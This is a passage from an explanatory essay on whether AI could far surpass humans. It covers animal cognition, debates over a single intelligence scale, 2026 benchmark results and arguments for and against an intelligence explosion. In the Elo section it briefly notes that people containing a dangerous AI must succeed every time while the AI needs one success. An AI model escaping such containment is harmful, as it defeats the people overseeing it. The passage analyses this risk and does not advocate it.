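Cantlon and Piantadosi call such proposals "silver bullets" and point out that researchers in each field tend to pick the ability they study. They also find partial versions of most of these abilities in other animals. Macaques can learn to group symbols into hierarchies with extra training, and crows and their relatives do at least as well. Humans can handle only a little recursion themselves. Hardly anyone can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of it.

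Animals' partial success doesn't rule out a threshold at which a small improvement greatly changes the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gives the example of a nuclear pile in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an online discussion. If each round of fission produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the one before, the reaction dies out. If each round produces 1.001 times as many, the reaction grows dangerously, and after 10,000 rounds there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start.

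Yudkowsky uses the example to explain how AI might improve itself, but it also fits culture. A species that forgets slightly more than it invents will stay where it is for a million years, but its knowledge will accumulate if it forgets slightly less. Humans could have started accumulating knowledge through a small gain in memory or copying, without a new mental organ. Language would still matter a great deal, because it makes copying much more accurate. It may matter less for thinking, since some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems.

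### Yudkowsky and Christiano on chimpanzees

Yudkowsky infers from this history that small changes in brains can produce enormous changes in power. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he noted that humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, but he thought better algorithms probably mattered more than size. He argued that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough, humans would have evolved much sooner. Herculano-Houzel's work suggests another reason for the delay, which is that larger brains needed too much food. Yudkowsky also thought that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output, so he expected better-designed minds to matter more than additional ones.

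Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as reviving older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano's reply, which Ngo quotes at length, goes roughly as follows:

- Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. There may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all of these, and evolution had little reason to find them.
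- Evolution can't look ahead. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even if their group gains a lot.
- When circumstances changed and these skills began to pay, selection for them could increase quickly, and so could the skills.
- AI developers try to make their systems useful all along. They should therefore pick up the simple improvements early, and usefulness should grow more smoothly.

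Christiano concludes that the sudden jump in human abilities is weak evidence about whether AI will make a similar jump. He still expects very fast change by ordinary standards. In what he calls a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an ape and produced a creature that could do vastly more things. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people could later build nuclear plants. So a small addition can make some designs hugely more general, and AI developers might come across one of these designs. He also denied that a system with 95 percent of the necessary technology should have even 10 percent of the impact, because chimpanzees have at least 95 percent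 of our brain technology and haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

He conceded that AI would plausibly become general while it was still simpler than a chimpanzee's brain, and that current training methods might take a different path from evolution's. But he thought Christiano had only shown that AI could develop smoothly, and was treating this as a reason to expect that it would.

Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". He put the probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture at 50 percent, and the probability that developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI at only 30 percent. Researchers have missed such improvements before, as when many gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. And because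 developers train a modern AI rather than design it in detail, they may select for the wrong skills, much as evolution did. In Christiano's favor, Ngo notes that people can make up for what an AI lacks, so it can be useful before it can do a whole job, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself.

The history of AI since 2021 fits Christiano's view somewhat better so far. Developers have sold each generation of language models while training the next, and there has been no single step like the one from chimpanzee to human, though one could still come. Christiano's argument is mainly about how suddenly AI will improve, so even if he is right, AI could still end up very far ahead of humans. Yudkowsky's example doesn't settle whether it will, because the amount of room above chimpanzees isn't direct evidence of how much there is above humans.

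### What each explanation implies for AI

If capacity made the difference, minds more capable than ours are probably possible. Food supply and the size of the birth canal limit human brains but not data centres. Cantlon and Piantadosi compare their theory to the way neural networks improve with size, sometimes with apparent jumps in ability, although other researchers dispute how real those jumps are. Cantlon and Piantadosi also say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. An AI that could hold forty items in mind might see patterns that we miss, just as we notice repetitions that are too long for a mind that can hold only three.

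However, their theory doesn't imply that another large increase would bring another change in kind. It identifies one important step, at about four items, and the next might be far away or might not exist. It also describes a way for people to extend their limits. Someone who knows the word "hundred" doesn't have to think of ten tens, and chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" can solve problems that usually defeat other chimpanzees. Writing and computers extend these limits much further, so people may be able to work out things that are too complex to hold in their heads.

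If humans pulled ahead because of culture, the advantage goes to whoever shares knowledge fastest and most accurately. AI looks strong on both counts, because a developer can copy a trained AI exactly, while training a human expert takes decades and much of the expertise dies with the person. But exact copying might also be a weakness. In Henrich's model, large groups improve because their members make different mistakes, some of which turn out to be useful, whereas identical copies may tend to make the same ones.

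AI has already had much of the benefit that culture gave humans, because it learns from what people have written. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that for most of evolution, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, so a sudden jump was bound to come once learners could build on what earlier ones knew. Developers don't train AI by starting again from nothing each time, so he sees little reason to expect the same jump. The difference between chimpanzees, which accumulate almost no knowledge, and humans, who accumulate a lot, may be bigger than any difference between humans and a system that accumulates knowledge better. People can also learn from whatever AI discovers, if someone can put it into a form they understand.

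If humans crossed a threshold into general-purpose thinking, there may be no further one to cross. In that case AI would differ from people only in speed and memory, as Deutsch argues, and the comparison with ants would fail at its most important point. Yudkowsky also believes in a threshold but draws the opposite conclusion, because he expects that an AI that crosses it could keep improving by adding hardware, which humans can't do. We can't learn from the history of apes whether there is a second threshold above the human level, since no known species has gone beyond that level.

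## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Anyone who says that AI will pass the human level needs a way to say where that level is. People usually picture intelligence as a single rising line, with an insect near the bottom, an ape further up, humans a little above the ape and a future AI far above humans. If such a line exists, a machine that keeps moving up it will eventually pass us. Several writers deny that it exists, and some of them conclude that "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything.

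### Kelly's case against the ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known objection to a single scale of intelligence in a 2017 blog post, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He compares the scale to the old idea that evolution climbs a ladder from fish through reptiles and mammals to us. He prefers a diagram by the biologist David Hillis, a disc with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches and people are both on the rim because each descends from three billion years of ancestors that reproduced successfully.

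Kelly thinks intelligence can't be measured on one scale because it consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and several sorts of memory. A mind can be strong in one and weak in another. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. If there were one scale, he argues, we should be able to put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order, and no one has a measure that does this.

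He also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. Engineers always have to trade one strength against another, and he sees no evidence that minds are an exception. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

This prediction offers limited reassurance, because the trade-off applies only when a designer has a fixed budget. A bigger budget can improve every ability at once. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems and found similar profiles at different overall levels, which means the better systems tended to be better across the board. A company can also put a chess program, a calculator and a language model behind one interface. If machines together outperformed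 people at everything, the effect on people would be much the same as if a single machine did.

Kelly also argues that intelligence probably has a limit, since speed, temperature and every other physical quantity seem to have one. He asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. They could be, but the limit could also be far above human intelligence. The AI Futures Project compares this kind of reasoning to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

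### Power has the same problem

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can put species on one scale of intelligence, but they don't think this matters much because they care about power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they redraw the familiar picture to show how technology has increased humanity's power. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with humans who had no technology.

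Switching to power doesn't solve the measurement problem, though. An army and a central bank can each do things the other can't, and there is no agreed way to add those things up. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that modern humans have more power than their ancestors, because the difference is enormous and almost every measure gives the same answer, but their opponents make the same argument about intelligence.

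### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) makes the point as a joke. Published on 1 April, a few weeks before Kelly's essay, it pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. The paper concedes that lamp posts already exceed humans "in narrow dimensions", but concludes that any future machine will be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others.

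"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" also parodies other defences of human superiority. It argues that people are universally large because they can always stand on a chair or on one another's shoulders, and that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. Eight years later, Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument seriously about people who have AI's help. A man standing on a train makes a larger object than the train alone, but he adds very little to its size.

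Scott Alexander used the parody in his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and added some puzzles, such as whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size. These are hard to answer, but no one has to answer them before saying that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. He thinks we can likewise say that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew without first settling the hard questions about intelligence.

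The jumbo jet is an easy case because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person. Economists call this dominance, meaning that one thing is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on at least one. Nobody has to decide how much each dimension counts, because every weighting that counts them all gives the same ranking. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to AI, calling an AI "supercompetent" when it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. The test is demanding because the AI must beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiation. It still leaves out how well the AI coordinates with others, which the paper treats separately.

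As most people define it, superintelligence requires an advantage in nearly every field, but not necessarily all of them, so the weight given to each ability still matters a little. Suppose an AI scores 90 on three abilities and 10 on a fourth, while a person scores 50 on all four. With equal weights, the AI averages 70 and the person 50. The person scores higher only if the fourth ability gets more than half the weight. That would usually be odd, but it might be reasonable if the fourth ability were noticing one's own mistakes, because a failure there can ruin everything else.

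So it makes sense to say that an AI could be far better than people at nearly everything, even without a single scale of intelligence. But the parody gives no reason to think this will happen. We know jumbo jets are large because people have built and measured them. Being better at nearly everything would also rank an AI above us, but it wouldn't show whether the gap was as large as the one between us and ants.

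An AI doesn't need to be better than people at everything to control them. Squirrels have always been better than us at remembering where acorns are buried, but we still decide whether to cut down their forest.

### Why IQ doesn't extend to machines

Psychologists rank people on a single scale with some success, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the standard model, in which more than 80 narrow abilities fall into broader groups, with a general factor called *g* at the top.

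In people, a high IQ score tends to go with wider abilities, but that pattern may not hold for anything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests without having those abilities. We would be wrong to infer them from a model's score.

Very high IQ scores are also a problem because an IQ only compares someone with other people, as Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence*. Psychologists originally divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Today they fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, about one person in 80 billion would have an IQ above 200, and only about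 8 billion people are alive, so an IQ of 1,000 wouldn't describe anything.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would work for a person, a fly or a computer program. They took their informal definition, about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

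- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
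- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, its weighted total over all the environments.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next number. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter think a good measure should also reward agents for expecting simple patterns.

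The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can play only one fairly complicated game. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but they suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

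No one can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make a practical test by approximating the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the measure only as inspiration for rough definitions. It defines AGI as roughly the level of a median human and artificial superintelligence as far above that level across virtually all tasks.

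The choice of weights is also partly arbitrary. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Changing it can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for choosing the weights.

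The total score also cannot exceed 1, because no agent can earn more than 1 in any environment and the weights add up to at most 1. If humans scored 0.5, no agent could score more than twice as much. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer could run, reaches the highest possible score.

The measure gives almost no weight to complicated environments. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe counts for less than one part in a million trillion trillion, and a hospital presumably takes far more than that. An AI could therefore have almost the same score as people and still run hospitals far better than they do.

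### What a growing lead is worth

Chess has a much more practical scale. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system that predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

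| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

The first 400 points of an Elo rating lead add 0.41 to the stronger player's expected score, the next 400 add about 0.08, and the 400 after that add less than 0.01. The gains shrink because no one can score more than 1 per game, however large the lead. So even if the gap between AI and humans keeps growing, it may eventually make little further difference to who wins a particular kind of contest. Much of the change could come while the gap is still fairly small.

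The weaker side's expected score falls by a factor of about ten with each further 400 points in the Elo gap. This matters if the weaker side has many chances and needs to succeed only once. People trying to contain a dangerous AI may be in the opposite position, where they have to succeed every time and the AI needs only one success. Even a small lead for the AI would then be a serious problem.

Elo ratings can't provide a single scale of intelligence, though. They compare players of one game, and adding 500 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predictions, so it makes no sense to call one player twice as good as another. They also don't measure the ability to do something new. In Conitzer's example, the ants had no idea that an antifungal treatment was possible, so a rating margin can't describe the humans' advantage at fighting fungus. And where luck decides most of the result,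 as it may in some kinds of forecasting, even a perfect player couldn't lead by 800 points.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, would give up the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they argue that there are too many possible goals and environments to combine into one number without arbitrary choices. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another model that is about as plausible would give a very different result.

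They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes makes mistakes that almost no person would make. A ridiculous mistake therefore doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that humans lack general intelligence.

The philosopher Susan Schneider warns against expecting AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. *From AGI to ASI* similarly predicts that the first AI with human-level generality will already be superhuman at many tasks. If that is right, there will be no clear moment when AI becomes equal to us.

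Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to remain better than AI at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. Their argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A different architecture is a good reason to expect AI to have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but AI could still improve until even its weakest abilities were above the human level.

Results from the first half of 2026 fit their description. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual report on AI, reports that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But the best model in a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1 percent right, compared with 90.1 percent for humans. In February, 53 models were asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and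 42 wrongly recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* credits the usual name for this pattern, "jagged intelligence", to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a cause he has suggested. Developers can train a model automatically on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. They have no such check for the quality of writing or business advice, so AI improves more slowly there. If Karpathy is right, the unevenness comes partly from how developers train AI, and a better way to judge answers could reduce it.

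By November the simplest failures seemed to matter less. Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's newest model before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called it "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still found important areas where it fell well behind people, but he thought these gaps were harder to describe because the problem was no longer simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's judgement rather than a controlled test.

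The remaining gaps seem to be mostly in long, messy work and in the physical world. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June test of projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks. The weaker models missed whole files, while the stronger ones missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. The 3 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often a human professional would meet every requirement. The physical gap is easier to see. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), citing the Stanford index, reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, many of which an ordinary adult does without much thought.

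## How the gap could keep widening, and what could stop it

AI's current weaknesses are poor evidence about whether its lead over people will keep growing, because a robot that can't load a dishwasher in 2026 may be able to in 2036. The lead may grow because computing power keeps getting cheaper, and digital systems can use more of it in ways that brains can't. It may also grow through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement in AI could help produce the next.

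### What more computing power buys

*From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, lists advantages that digital systems have over brains. A current language model can take in several books in seconds. Developers can also speed up a system's thinking by running each step faster or running more steps at once. They can enlarge its working memory by adding hardware, which nobody can do for a person.

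Besides copying a trained system exactly, a developer can pause it, back it up and restart it years later. Identical copies working on different tasks can also share what they learn. The developer can average the small changes that each copy's experience would make to the network and apply the average to all of them. People have to put what they learned into words, and much of it is lost. But sharing has limits for machines too, because a record of someone else's actions may lack the information about cause and effect that a learner needs to make its own decisions.

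These advantages grow with computing power, or compute. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on it rises to about 2.5 times the previous year's level, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying the three gains gives about 11, which *From AGI to ASI* rounds down to a tenfold annual rise in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Spending probably can't keep growing that fast for a decade, because budgets would reach about 9,500 times today's. But even if spending stayed flat, the cost of running a given AI job would fall to a quarter each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 after a decade.

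Faster computers help people too, but less, because people still read and talk at the same speed. But the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because so little information can get in and out of their heads. A machine without that limit may not need such ideas and may never learn to form them.

The gap could keep widening without an AI that improves itself. Even if people designed every future system, cheaper compute would give AI more speed, memory and copies. Chip production and budgets would then limit how fast the gap widened.

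### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which may surprise anyone who knows the essay only as a warning. His argument, which most writers date to 1965, goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
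2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Most of the later debate is about the fourth step, which Good left unstated. Even if a machine could design a better successor, the next improvement could be so much harder that the gains shrink towards zero.

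The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the steps out more carefully in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
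3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise applies only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops people or machines from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows for slower change than its reputation suggests.

One of Chalmers's reasons for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people first build AI, because improving some methods doesn't produce greater intelligence. Getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent, and a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and Chalmers expects the same to be true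 of learning algorithms.

The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A system 10 percent better than its maker could then build one 10 percent better than itself. A hundred such steps would multiply the starting level by nearly 14,000, so the thesis doesn't have to hold forever for the gap to become very large.

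Chalmers also describes how the growth in intelligence could level off. A 10 percent gain in one generation might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising but would never get more than about 21 percent above where it started. He also allows that intelligence may have an upper limit, or that more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

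The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. So Chalmers offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence and needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. If programming ability explodes, other abilities will follow only as far as they are linked to it. He finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

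His definition is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's position because it fixes the human level at today's standard and counts people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial. If people used AI to become vastly more intelligent than anyone is now, that would prove him right. He expects such hybrids to be only an early stage, because the biological part would hold them back.

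### A simple model of growth

A short equation shows what would have to be true for improvement to accelerate:

dI/dt = k × I^r

- I is AI's capability, on a scale where it starts at 1.
- dI/dt is the speed at which capability is rising.
- k sets the overall pace. With k = 1 a year, capability starts out rising by one unit a year.
- r says how much the current level of capability affects the speed of further improvement. When capability rises by 1 percent, the speed rises by about r percent.

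If r isn't 1, the solution is I = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r)), where t is the time in years. With r = 0.5, capability after four years is (1 + 2)², or 9. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and capability after four years is e⁴, or about 55.

| r | Capability after four years | Percentage growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | Falls |
| 0.5 | 9 | Falls, more slowly |
| 1 | About 55 | Stays the same |
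| 1.1 | About 165 | Rises, and capability becomes infinite after ten years |
| 2 | No value | Rises, and capability becomes infinite after one year |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model in the last two rows must stop applying before capability does. The percentage growth rate keeps rising without outside help if r is above 1, and keeps falling if r is below 1. Even when the rate falls, capability has no ceiling. With r = 0.5, capability reaches 36 after ten years and continues to rise.

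The proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1 if every generation takes equally long to design the next. If faster machines also finish the design work sooner, r rises to 2. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and AIs running on the newest computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this argument in 1985, and Chalmers calls the process a speed explosion. The argument assumes that design work is all thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

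### Why the growth might not last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could approach human intelligence. He objects only to the growth that people expect afterwards. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Exponential growth is much slower. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold.

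His first objection is that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason not to assume that AI's fast growth will continue, but it doesn't show when that growth will slow.

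A more specific objection is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found the same pattern in computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up its pace only by putting in far more money and people.

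The chip figures give a rough value for r. Transistor counts that double every two years grow by a factor of about 3 million in 43 years. If research effort had stayed constant, the growth rate at the end would have been an eighteenth of the starting rate. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to I^(r − 1), so 3 million to the power of r − 1 must equal 1/18, which makes r about 0.8. This assumes that twice the effort produces twice the progress.

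So with a fixed number of researchers, chip progress would have slowed. But once AI does the research, better AI amounts to more and better researchers. If research effort rose in proportion to capability, the same figures would give an r of 1.8. Thorstad replies that fishing-out happens whoever does the research. That's true, but if research effort keeps growing, it can sustain progress for a long time even as new ideas get harder to find. Bloom's figures are therefore a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but they don't show whether AI's own contribution could outweigh them.

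Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't improve, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. AI research includes steps that AI can't easily speed up, such as building power stations and chip factories. This is a strong argument against explosive growth over days or weeks, but a weaker one over decades, when people and machines would have time to work on the slowest step.

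Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Transistor counts rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

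The chess result is less damaging than it looks, because when a player gains Elo points steadily, the ratio of its expected score to that of an opponent of constant strength grows exponentially. Whether performance grew slowly depends on the scale used to measure it, a problem Chalmers had pointed out in his own argument. But anyone who infers a huge rise in intelligence from a huge rise in computing power still has to explain how the two are connected.

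Chalmers had offered only one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis, the difference between Alan Turing and an average human, which he thought was fairly small but which led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. They leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

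He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who models the rate of AI progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom gives reasons why the difficulty might be low for a while. For example, once researchers had a working copy of a human brain, they could quickly simplify it to run faster. But a burst of easy improvements falls far short of growth over several orders of magnitude.

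### Endless human growth and a widening gap

AI could leave people behind through exponential growth alone, without an intelligence explosion. Suppose human capability starts at 1 and grows by 3 percent a year forever, while AI capability starts at 0.01 and doubles every year. AI catches up when 0.01 × 2^t = 1.03^t, which happens after about seven years.

| Years | Humans | AI | AI divided by humans |
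| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 1.81 | 10,486 | About 5,800 |

These numbers are invented, and they depend on a single scale of capability, which may not exist. But they show that people could improve every year, without limit, and still fall further behind.

People could keep up if AI raised their growth rate to match its own, which would keep the ratio between them constant. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that better tools make people more capable, so it uses a fixed human standard for comparison. To count as superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The fixed standard makes the term easier to apply, but a system could meet it without leaving behind people who have the technology of 2030.

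The gap would also close eventually if AI stopped improving and people didn't. In the example, if AI got stuck at its year-ten level, people growing at 3 percent a year would pass it about 69 years later. But it's hard to see why only AI would stop, since any law of physics that stopped it would also apply to people and their tools.

### Without limit and far above humans

AI would not have to improve without limit to get far above humans, and it almost certainly won't improve without limit. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless increases in speed and intelligence, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. Food supply and the birth canal limited the size of our brains, so it would be a coincidence if they were close to what physics allows.

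Engineers are already approaching some physical limits on how much computation fits on one chip. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that too much power would overheat them. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. A company that can't shrink its transistors any further can still buy more chips, so money and electricity are more likely to limit AI as a whole.

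Extra computing power barely helps with some problems. Suppose a program looks for the best plan by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each additional choice doubles the number of combinations. If one computer can handle at most 60 choices, an AI running on hardware a thousand times as powerful could handle only about 70, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A million times the power would get it to about 80.

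A better method can help much more than better hardware. If the time a search takes doubled with every tenth choice rather than with every choice, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add about 100 choices instead of ten. Many computer scientists believe that for some problems, even the best method takes time that grows exponentially in the hardest cases. This belief is usually stated as the exponential time hypothesis. *From AGI to ASI* reports that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. If one is correct, some searches can be done in less time than people thought.

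AI also doesn't always need the best plan. A delivery company with a good route has little to gain from a perfect one, and a rival that finds good plans quickly may need no other advantage. So exponential growth in the computation required would prevent anyone from solving some large problems perfectly, but it wouldn't keep AI near the human level. In some fields, such as forecasting, chance may keep AI near that level because part of the error is irreducible. How far AI could get ahead probably varies greatly by task.

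### The pace of progress in 2026

People disagree about whether AI is already improving itself partly because they mean different things by it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or that works without people. In the loosest sense, AI has been improving itself for years.

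METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, gives the figures.

| Year | System | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
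| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

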